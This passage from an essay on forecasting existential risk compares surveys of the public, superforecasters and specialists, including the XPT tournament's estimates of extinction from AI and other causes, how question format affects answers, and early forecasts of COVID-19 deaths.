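| Randle and Eckersley | 2,073 adults in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, 2013 | Chance that humans will be wiped out in the next 100 years, on an 11-point scale | 24% said 50% or more; mean about 25% |
| YouGov, Britain | 1,747 adults, January 2022 | Years until humans die out | 3% said under 100 years; 23% never; 27% didn't know |
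| XPT, first question | 912 college graduates, 2022 | Percentage chance of extinction by 2100 | Median 5% |
| XPT, second question | The same sample | "1 in X" chance of extinction by 2100, after examples of rare events | Median 1 in 15 million |
| YouGov, US | 1,000 adult citizens, April 2023 | How likely extinction is within various periods, in words | At least somewhat likely within 10 years: 18%; 100 years: 34%; 1,000 years: 51% |
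| Coleman and colleagues | Americans, in a project with 2,147 participants in the US and China | Chance of extinction this century | Median 5% |
| Billet and colleagues | 1,409 Americans | Whether the world will end in their lifetime | About a third said yes |
| Jain | 3,008 registered US voters, May and June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said it was likely |

### Years, scales and words

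The two British results are hard to reconcile. In 2013, 19 percent of Randle and Eckersley's British respondents put the chance of humanity dying out within 100 years at 50 percent or more. Anyone who believes that should also expect humans to last less than 100 years, but only 3 percent of YouGov's British respondents gave that answer in 2022. It would be odd if people had become so much calmer over those nine years, since the second poll took place during a pandemic. In that poll, 25 percent said the world's response to COVID-19 had reduced their confidence in humanity's ability to survive a threat of extinction, while 19 percent said it had increased it.

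The answer options probably explain more of the difference. YouGov let people say that humans would never die out, or that they did not know, and half chose one of these. Randle and Eckersley's respondents had to choose a number from 0 to 10 on a scale taken from research into what consumers plan to buy. The label for 0 was "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)", and the label for 1 was "very slight possibility (1 in 10)". Nobody could answer 1 in 1,000, and a person who thought the chance was 4 percent had to choose between 1 percent and 10 percent. Most of the options were also fairly high probabilities, which may have led people to think that a sensible answer lay near the middle.

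Answers in words are no easier to interpret. In YouGov's American poll, 70 percent of people thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62 percent thought the same of an act of God. Those figures add up to 132 percent, so at least 32 percent of people gave both answers. If they took "likely" to mean a chance above 50 percent, they contradicted themselves, because two separate causes of extinction can't both be that likely. They more probably meant that each was a real possibility.

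The share of Americans who call extinction from AI likely also varies a great deal between polls. It was 44 percent in YouGov's 2023 poll and 27 percent in the poll Jain reports. Android Central describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo in which most Americans said that AI would destroy humanity someday and 61 percent said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both predictions could come true, but these results suggest that some people will call almost any statement likely if a pollster asks.

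### Fifty-fifty, averages and careless answers

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people who answer "50 percent" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. A researcher who takes this answer literally will count someone with no opinion as thinking extinction is as likely as survival.

People who chose 50 percent to mean "I don't know" can explain only part of Randle and Eckersley's result. In their survey, 24 percent of people put the chance of extinction at 50 percent or more, including 14 percent who chose 50 or 60. Even if all of those 14 percent meant that they did not know, the other 10 percent still thought extinction at least 70 percent likely. The label for 50 percent was "fairly good possibility", which should have discouraged some people from using it to express ignorance.

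A few very high answers can also raise the mean and make the public look more alarmed than most people are. Randle and Eckersley's mean was about 25 percent, but 61 percent of their respondents chose 20 percent or less, so the median was at most 20 percent.

The median can be misleading too when opinion is divided. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) mentions the research organisation's earlier survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent. The XPT's public sample gave 2 percent for the same risk by the same date.

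Many of these samples came from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. Researchers can choose members who match the population in age, sex and region, as Randle and Eckersley did, but they can't easily ensure that people read the questions. Randle and Eckersley's questionnaire took 35 to 40 minutes. If 10 percent of the participants got bored and clicked at random, they would add more than 5 percentage points to the share who seem to think extinction at least as likely as not, because six of the 11 possible answers were 50 percent or higher. Such answers matter little in a close election poll, where they fall on both sides, but they can greatly inflate apparent support for a rare opinion.

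Survey results can also be skewed by people who take part because the subject interests them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. People who go to such a talk may already be more worried about AI than the general public. Attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The lowest available answer was "under 5%", so the survey could not distinguish an estimate of 4% from one of one in a billion. Members of a general panel are less likely to have joined because of an interest in extinction, so self-selection of this kind should affect their answers much less.

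### The end of the world is not always extinction

In a survey that Pew Research Center published in December 2022, 58 percent of Americans did not believe that we are living in the end times. The other four in ten don't necessarily expect humans to die out, because many Christians believe the end times lead to the return of Christ and eternal life for the saved.

Some people who were asked about extinction seem to have had a religious ending in mind. Of Randle and Eckersley's respondents who put the chance of extinction at 50 percent or more, 58 percent agreed that "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil in the world", compared with 29 percent of the others. Americans were also much more likely to agree (47 percent) than respondents in the other three countries (31 to 33 percent), which may help explain why more Americans gave high probabilities of extinction.

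People can expect an apocalypse without being afraid of it. In YouGov's American poll, 70 percent thought nuclear weapons were likely to end humanity, and 66 percent were concerned about it. While 62 percent thought an act of God was likely to end humanity, only 42 percent were concerned. Billet and colleagues measured five aspects of belief about the end of the world, including whether people think it will ultimately be good or bad. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and who believe that their own actions matter, can tolerate threats that distress others.

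Beliefs about what will cause the end also affect what people want to do about it. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a research summary from UBC Psychology at Billet's former university, reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global risks. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. They may do too little about engineered pandemics, but not because normalcy bias or a lack of remembered disasters has made them think the world is safe.

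### One chance in 15 million

The strongest evidence that how the question is asked affects the answer comes from the XPT's public survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, first asked people for percentages and got medians of 5 percent for extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. It then asked the same sample again, but first gave ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, people gave the chance of extinction by filling in X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

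The two medians for extinction from any cause, 5 percent and 1 in 15 million, differ by a factor of 750,000. With eight billion people alive, they amount to 400 million and about 530 expected deaths, respectively.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Karger, the institute's research director, about this result. Karger thinks people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. As an example, he recalled an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she had to be an optimist about the chance of AI causing human extinction, and put it at about 15 percent.

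The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The format alone could matter, because a person who types 1 or 5 percent to mean "very unlikely" can write "1 in a million" or "1 in a billion" to express the same opinion. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5 percent". If so, they would need a smaller probability to express the same worry in the "1 in X" format. This effect fits the direction of the change, but it can hardly explain its size.

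The examples could have anchored people's estimates, as the wheel of fortune did with guesses about the United Nations. Karger said the institute later removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that was left. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else on the list, in which case their estimates depended on how far down the list went.

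Answering a second time may also have affected people's estimates. Someone who has said 5 percent and then reads a list of tiny probabilities could easily conclude, when asked again, that her first answer was too high. To separate these effects, researchers could divide new participants into four groups, answering in percentages or in "1 in X", with or without examples. If people who used "1 in X" without examples still gave a median near 1 in 20, the examples or the repetition would explain the fall.

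People gave the lower answer after receiving more information, but that doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After learning that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because lightning and stings are similar kinds of accident and she had some idea which was more common. People can infer very little about nuclear war from it. If the list had instead included the chance of a world war in a given century, people might have given a much higher estimate.

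The two sets of answers are much closer on the relative size of the risks. When participants answered in percentages, the median for extinction caused by AI was two fifths of the median for extinction from any cause, and in the "1 in X" format it was half. Participants may therefore have had a rough idea of how much AI contributed to the danger but no idea how large the danger was.

The institute has since tried to find better ways of asking. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, proposed testing whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answers. They also planned to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike. By September 2024, a team under Pavel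 Atanasov had collected a few hundred people's forecasts of events with known probabilities. Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers, but he did not know whether a larger sample would show the same result.

Paying people could also improve their estimates. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions about the near future. A third had no incentive, a third could earn money for accuracy, and a third could earn money for predicting superforecasters' answers. Both groups with an incentive were more accurate than the group without one. Researchers can't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts of extinction, but they can pay people now for predicting what superforecasters say. That would give people a reason to think harder, although it would also push their estimates towards what they think superforecasters believe.

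### Which dangers come to mind

Most surveys about the causes of extinction give people a list, but in 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down causes in their own words. It weighted the answers to represent the population. The table compares its results with polls in which Britons chose up to three causes from YouGov's list.

| Cause | From a list, January 2022 | From a list, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | From a list, 2023 | In their own words, 2024 |
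|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 43% | 61% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 42% | 41% | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 30% | – | 29% | 37% |
| AI | 7% | – | 17% | 9% |

Climate change came first only when people had to think of causes for themselves. AI came far behind the other three in every survey that included it, even though the news had covered its dangers widely by 2024. People who do not write down AI may still consider it dangerous once a pollster mentions it, so the last column is better evidence of which causes come to mind than of which ones people consider dangerous.

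News affects which dangers people choose. YouGov found that the share choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points after the invasion of Ukraine, while the shares choosing other causes hardly changed. That share was still about two thirds in January 2025, according to *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article by London CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. The share choosing AI more than doubled between early 2022 and 2023, a period in which ChatGPT became famous. Yet YouGov (2023) found that people were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. News coverage may therefore change which danger people have in mind more than it changes how likely they think extinction is.

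The availability heuristic only partly predicts these results. In YouGov's American poll, an alien invasion came last of nine possible causes, at 25 percent, behind a global inability to have children at 36 percent. If people judged dangers only by how easily they could picture them, an alien invasion should seem fairly likely, since it is the subject of many films. People apparently also consider whether a story is plausible.

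### Is there an estimate that could be too low?

Three separate surveys of the public found a median estimate of 5 percent, but people in one of them also gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The XPT's specialists gave a median of 6 percent and its superforecasters 1 percent. By the specialists' standards, 5 percent is not much of an underestimate, but 1 in 15 million would be a drastic one. A writer could therefore cite the same people as evidence that the public rates the risk nearly as high as specialists do, or hundreds of thousands of times lower.

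People probably didn't believe either number before the survey. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris write that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. If this applies to extinction, the public may underestimate the danger in everyday life and overestimate it in surveys. Normalcy bias and the lack of a remembered precedent could still affect how people live and vote, even though the percentages they give look high.

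People's attitudes towards extinction seem more stable than the probabilities they give. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, right after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in its development. Critics suspected that the earlier questions had influenced the answers. YouGov repeated the poll with 1,000 people, removed or moved those questions, and added eight other possible causes of extinction. In both polls, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Coleman and colleagues also found that people's views on how much priority preventing extinction deserves were hard to change with arguments.

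Those views do not fit a literal reading of 5 percent very well. Coleman and colleagues' American participants thought the chance of extinction would have to be about 30 percent before preventing it became society's highest priority. They wanted society to spend far more on prevention, but considered it one important issue among several. In the poll Jain reports, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but 25 percent of voters thought so without ranking AI among their two most important issues. That leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and ranked AI that highly.

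These people may give too little weight to an enormous loss, as research on scope insensitivity would suggest. They may also doubt that anyone can prevent it. But perhaps they say "5 percent" or "likely" without believing the danger is that large, in which case their priorities are more reasonable than they look.

Comparisons with familiar events could help separate these explanations. A coin has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. If a respondent says extinction this century has a 5 percent chance, but also that ten heads in a row is more likely, she probably does not believe the 5 percent figure. A series of such comparisons could narrow down what she does believe, if she has a consistent view, without asking her for a number.

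## Do skilled generalist forecasters underestimate unprecedented events?

The usual biases describe superforecasters less well than any other group of outsiders. Superforecasters earned the title by putting accurate probabilities on elections, prices and wars, and most of them can tell 2 percent from 1 in 300,000. If ordinary errors of judgement were the only reason outsiders' estimates are low, superforecasters should roughly agree with specialists. In the XPT, however, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was a sixth of the specialists'. The specialists may be too worried, or forecasting elections and prices may be poor training for forecasting events that have never happened.

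### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were specialists. They first made forecasts privately, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next they joined mixed teams, and finally they saw other teams' conclusions. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the organisers asked them to explain their reasons, which came to more than five million words.

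Every participant estimated the chance of a catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. They also answered a random selection of 45 questions about nearer events, such as how much money a developer would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024.

The institute set aside money to reward accurate forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly. For the later dates, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants earned more if they correctly predicted what other superforecasters and specialists would say. They also paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most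 useful.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Superforecasters had the higher scores because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they could know each other's views well without being better at estimating the risks.

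### Where the estimates differ

Specialists' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and superforecasters' was 9 percent. The table gives the median estimates for extinction by cause. For AI and nuclear war, the specialists are those who work on the danger being estimated.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
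| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |

The groups disagreed almost as much, proportionally, about extinction from nuclear war as about extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points, but the proportional difference matters more for expected loss.

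Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to leave almost nobody alive. The result is about 30 percent for specialists and about 11 percent for superforecasters. Superforecasters thought a catastrophe was about half as likely as specialists did, and they also thought humanity was more likely to survive one.

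The agreement about natural causes shows that superforecasters did not simply give lower numbers for everything. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that both groups used past data well where it existed and diverged only on events without precedent. His own example does not fit this neatly, because the historical record implied about a 20 percent chance of a large natural pandemic by 2100, but specialists said 8 percent and superforecasters 4 percent. Both groups presumably allowed for modern medicine, but by different amounts. Even with centuries of data, forecasters have to judge how far to depart from the historical record.

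Four months of discussion did little to close the gap. AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 6 percent to 3, while superforecasters' fell from 0.5 percent to 0.38. Many more specialists than superforecasters dropped out, which makes these changes hard to interpret. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is more comfortable to do when they can't be proved wrong for decades.

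### Three months or six

Skilled forecasters might overlook how long a period a question covers, as the public may have done when it gave the same median for nuclear extinction by 2030 as by 2050. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research team first identified superforecasters, tested them for this with a question about Syria. His team asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government was to fall within three months, and asked others the same question for six months. Kahneman predicted that the answers would hardly differ, because people would judge how shaky the government looked and forget about the period.

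He was right about ordinary forecasters, who gave 40 percent for three months and 41 percent for six. Superforecasters gave 15 and 24 percent. If the risk is constant, a 15 percent chance over three months implies a 28 percent chance over six, so superforecasters came close to the right adjustment even though each forecaster saw only one version of the question. Their lower forecasts were also more accurate, because Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

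Superforecasters' estimates in the XPT were also sensitive to the time horizon. The table compares their median estimates of the probability of a catastrophe with those implied by a constant yearly risk, extrapolated from their 2030 estimate.

| Chance of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, superforecasters' median | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Any cause, at a constant rate | 0.85% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
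| Nuclear war, superforecasters' median | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear war, at a constant rate | 0.50% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Each person answered for all three dates, which makes this an easier test than the one about Assad, but the medians follow the compounding formula well. For extinction, the medians rise much faster, from 0.01 percent by 2030 to 1 percent by 2100, a hundredfold increase over a period about ten times as long. Superforecasters evidently expected the world to become more dangerous. Neither neglect of cumulative risk nor a belief that the future will resemble the present can explain why their estimates are lower than specialists'.

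### What short questions can teach

Superforecasters' skill on short questions is well established. Most qualified by finishing a year in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best of them scored 0.14 in the second year, where lower is better and random guessing would have scored 0.53. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which would not happen by luck alone. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters forecast about as accurately 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 80 days ahead.

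When the XPT began, the year 2100 was about 28,000 days away, some 70 times as far as that. The questions were also different. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most research on good forecasting uses questions whose true probability lies between 20 and 80 percent. On short-term questions, forecasters learn that "no change" is usually the right answer, because few governments fall in any given three months. That lesson still holds for most questions about the next 80 years, but it could mislead forecasters about a rare event that transforms the world.

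The usual way of scoring forecasts does little to correct errors about rare events. The tournaments used the Brier score, which for a single event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

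Nobody can avoid the first part on the right, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second part is the cost of a wrong forecast. If the true chance is 1 percent and someone forecasts 0.1 percent, the cost is

(0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081.

*Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* explains that the original tournaments added the squared errors for the event and for its absence. This doubles the penalty to 0.000162, which is still negligible. The next table compares it with the penalties for other errors and with those under a logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

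| True chance | Forecast | Average cost, Brier score | Average cost, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 1% | 6% | 0.0025 | 0.033 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.022 |

On average, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 60 percent for an event with a 70 percent chance over 120 times as much as a forecast of 1 in 1,000 for a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance. Under the logarithmic rule, the first penalty is only about one and a half times the second. Both rules give the best average score to honest and accurate forecasts, so neither gives forecasters a reason to understate a risk. But a forecaster trying to improve a Brier score will gain far more by working on elections than by asking whether a disaster has a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

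Luck can also hide the error. Suppose two forecasters answer ten questions about unrelated events that each have a 1 percent chance of happening. One correctly says 1 percent every time, and the other says 0.1 percent. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of the events will happen and the second forecaster will get the better score. A tournament that selects people by their scores is therefore unlikely to weed out those who underestimate rare events.

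*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and ten XPT participants answered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions, and that most of them were superforecasters. Zero is hard to defend for any of these dangers, but it barely worsens a forecaster's Brier score. These answers were too few to affect the medians much.

This shows only that short tournaments would not have revealed whether superforecasters underestimate rare events. They might overestimate them instead. The public's estimate dropped from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million after the institute showed people a list of rare events. When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not yet shown that list to superforecasters or specialists. Superforecasters are probably harder to sway because they are fluent with small numbers, but their 1 percent estimate might also fall if they saw the list.

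### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on four of them, superforecasters by more. Three were about scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

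| Question | Probability specialists gave to what happened | Probability superforecasters gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The rapid improvement of language models was behind all four surprises, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to get every question wrong. The evidence is therefore closer to a single surprise that specialists thought two or three times as likely as generalists did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists by a factor of about 65, but that calculation assumes the surprises were unrelated.

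Astral Codex Ten quotes an account of the discussions by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He thought a reasonable person going by news headlines would see 75 years of exaggerated claims about AI. Superforecasters are good at their usual questions in large part because they rely on past patterns, but in this case the pattern broke.

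Both groups made the opposite mistake with climate technology. They overestimated progress, and specialists were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

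Superforecasters thus expected less change than specialists did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably and may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. On AI, superforecasters were, roughly speaking, too reluctant to extend the trend.

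The most accurate participants did not agree about the risk of extinction, so others cannot settle the question by adopting their view. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Karger had expected this, since participants who disagreed sharply about the danger of AI had given similar forecasts for the next few years. The questions that resolve in 2030 may separate them better. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and specialists gave it 9 percent.

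None of the 38 questions tested anyone on a catastrophe that happened. Forecasts about the COVID-19 pandemic come closer to doing so.

### Catching up on AI

Superforecasters were slow at first to change their minds about the danger. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few XPT participants, and most of them kept their estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten.

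Superforecasters no longer expect advanced AI later than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. Both experts and superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a strict definition that involves outperforming highly skilled professionals in almost all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the XPT, specialists had expected advanced AI in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060, but the definitions differ, so the dates are not directly comparable.

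The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the rise among experts (7.86 to 8.06). The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

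Both groups may still be underestimating AI. In the 2026 survey, participants predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

### Faster change and greater danger

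Someone who underestimates how fast the world will change may underestimate both catastrophes and the measures that protect against them, since both are changes. For example, they may fail to foresee both a dangerous engineered virus and the vaccine that stops it. Overestimating change can also lead people to underestimate catastrophe, as when a mistaken belief in rapid progress on clean energy makes climate change look less dangerous than it is.

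The XPT's closing survey gives some idea of how much superforecasters' views on how soon AGI would arrive affected their estimates of danger. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1 percent. The specialists' median rose from 2 percent to 6. The assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate, but the result was still only half the specialists' original estimate. The effect of timing may be larger than this, since AGI in 2035 might be more dangerous than AGI in 2070. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once AGI exists.

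Participants' forecasts of economic growth show the same pattern. Specialists gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, whether from AI or any other cause, and superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that specialists gave a 16 percent chance that AI would transform the economy by 2070, and superforecasters gave 3.8 percent. Superforecasters could accept that machines would become very capable and still doubt that the world would change so abruptly.

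A later project by the institute brought together 22 people, half from a worried group that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent and half from a sceptical group that put it at 0.1 percent. Many of them spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI at 30 percent, not far below the worried group's 40 percent. They disagreed mainly about when the danger would arrive. Resolving the best short-term question they could find would close only about 1 of the roughly 25 percentage points between them by 2030.

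A forecaster who is wrong about the date could still fail to do enough in time, but superforecasters did not dismiss AI, even though their estimates were low. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Superforecasters and specialists both gave AI the largest share.

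## Who underestimated disasters whose size is now known?

In the first months of COVID-19, researchers and forecasting companies asked specialists, superforecasters and ordinary people how bad the pandemic would get. Most of the early guesses were too low. In several other outbreaks, though, officials warned of far more deaths than occurred.

### Experts and laypeople in Britain

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020, a little over two weeks into Britain's first lockdown. Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and the rest included 19 epidemiologists and a virologist. Everyone predicted what four figures would be at the end of the year, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75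 percent chance of containing the true answer.

The table shows each group's median prediction and, in brackets, the share of people whose range contained the outcome. Some laypeople found the instructions hard to follow, so the researchers also separately analyzed the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test.

| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
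|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | About 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |

Experts and laypeople both underestimated deaths and infections, and laypeople were further off. The difference was modest for deaths, where the typical expert predicted two fifths of the true toll and the typical layperson about a quarter. For infections, the laypeople's median prediction was too low by a factor of 25.

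Laypeople overestimated the virus's fatality rate. They thought it would kill 40 of every 1,000 people it infected in Britain, more than three times the true figure, while the experts' median was slightly too low. Laypeople also greatly underestimated the number of infections, so their two errors partly cancelled out. If they had combined their median for infections with the correct fatality rate, they would have predicted only about 3,000 deaths.

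General optimism would not make people overestimate the chance that an infected person dies. Some laypeople may have done so because they were thinking of confirmed cases instead of infections. Britain was mainly testing hospital patients at the time, so relatively few cases were confirmed and a large share of those people died. Recchia and colleagues suggest that experts did better on these questions because they had seen early estimates of the fatality rate.

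Both the experts and the laypeople were also overconfident. If their ranges had been as reliable as they thought, each person's would have contained three of the four outcomes on average, but the experts' contained 1.8 and the laypeople's 0.5. Asking for a single figure first may have anchored people to it and made their ranges narrower. The forecasters had to predict politics as well as biology, because much of the death toll came in a second wave that autumn, and its size depended partly on what the government did.

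Recchia and colleagues cite another early survey, from mid-March 2020, in which Germans predicted their country's death toll for the year. The true toll passed the median prediction 16 days later. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that British healthcare workers and other members of the public also underestimated the pandemic's scale and duration that month, though the healthcare workers came closer.

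### Modellers and superforecasters in the first weeks

Professional epidemic modelers also underestimated COVID-19 case counts at first. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports on 13 surveys of such modelers, conducted between February and May 2020 with about 19 participants each. In the first four surveys, the group's median forecast of reported US cases at the end of the same week was on average 51 percent below the actual count. In the later surveys, its overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out.

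Forecasts for two weeks ahead were further off. Recchia and colleagues describe the survey of 16 and 17 March, in which 18 modellers predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. The count reached 139,061, and 15 of the 18 had given a highest figure below that. Over two weeks, a small error in the estimated growth rate has a large effect on the forecast. Cases multiply by about 25 in that time if they double every three days, but by only about 11 if they double every four days.

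The modellers did better at recognising how bad the year might be. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans were known to have died, they put the chance of more than 250,000 US deaths in 2020 at 45 percent. Their median forecasts were still too low, ranging from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, when the true figure was at least 337,000. But the group's combined range contained the eventual toll in all five surveys that asked about it. Combining the forecasts helped because people who disagree produce a wide range between them, even if each is overconfident.

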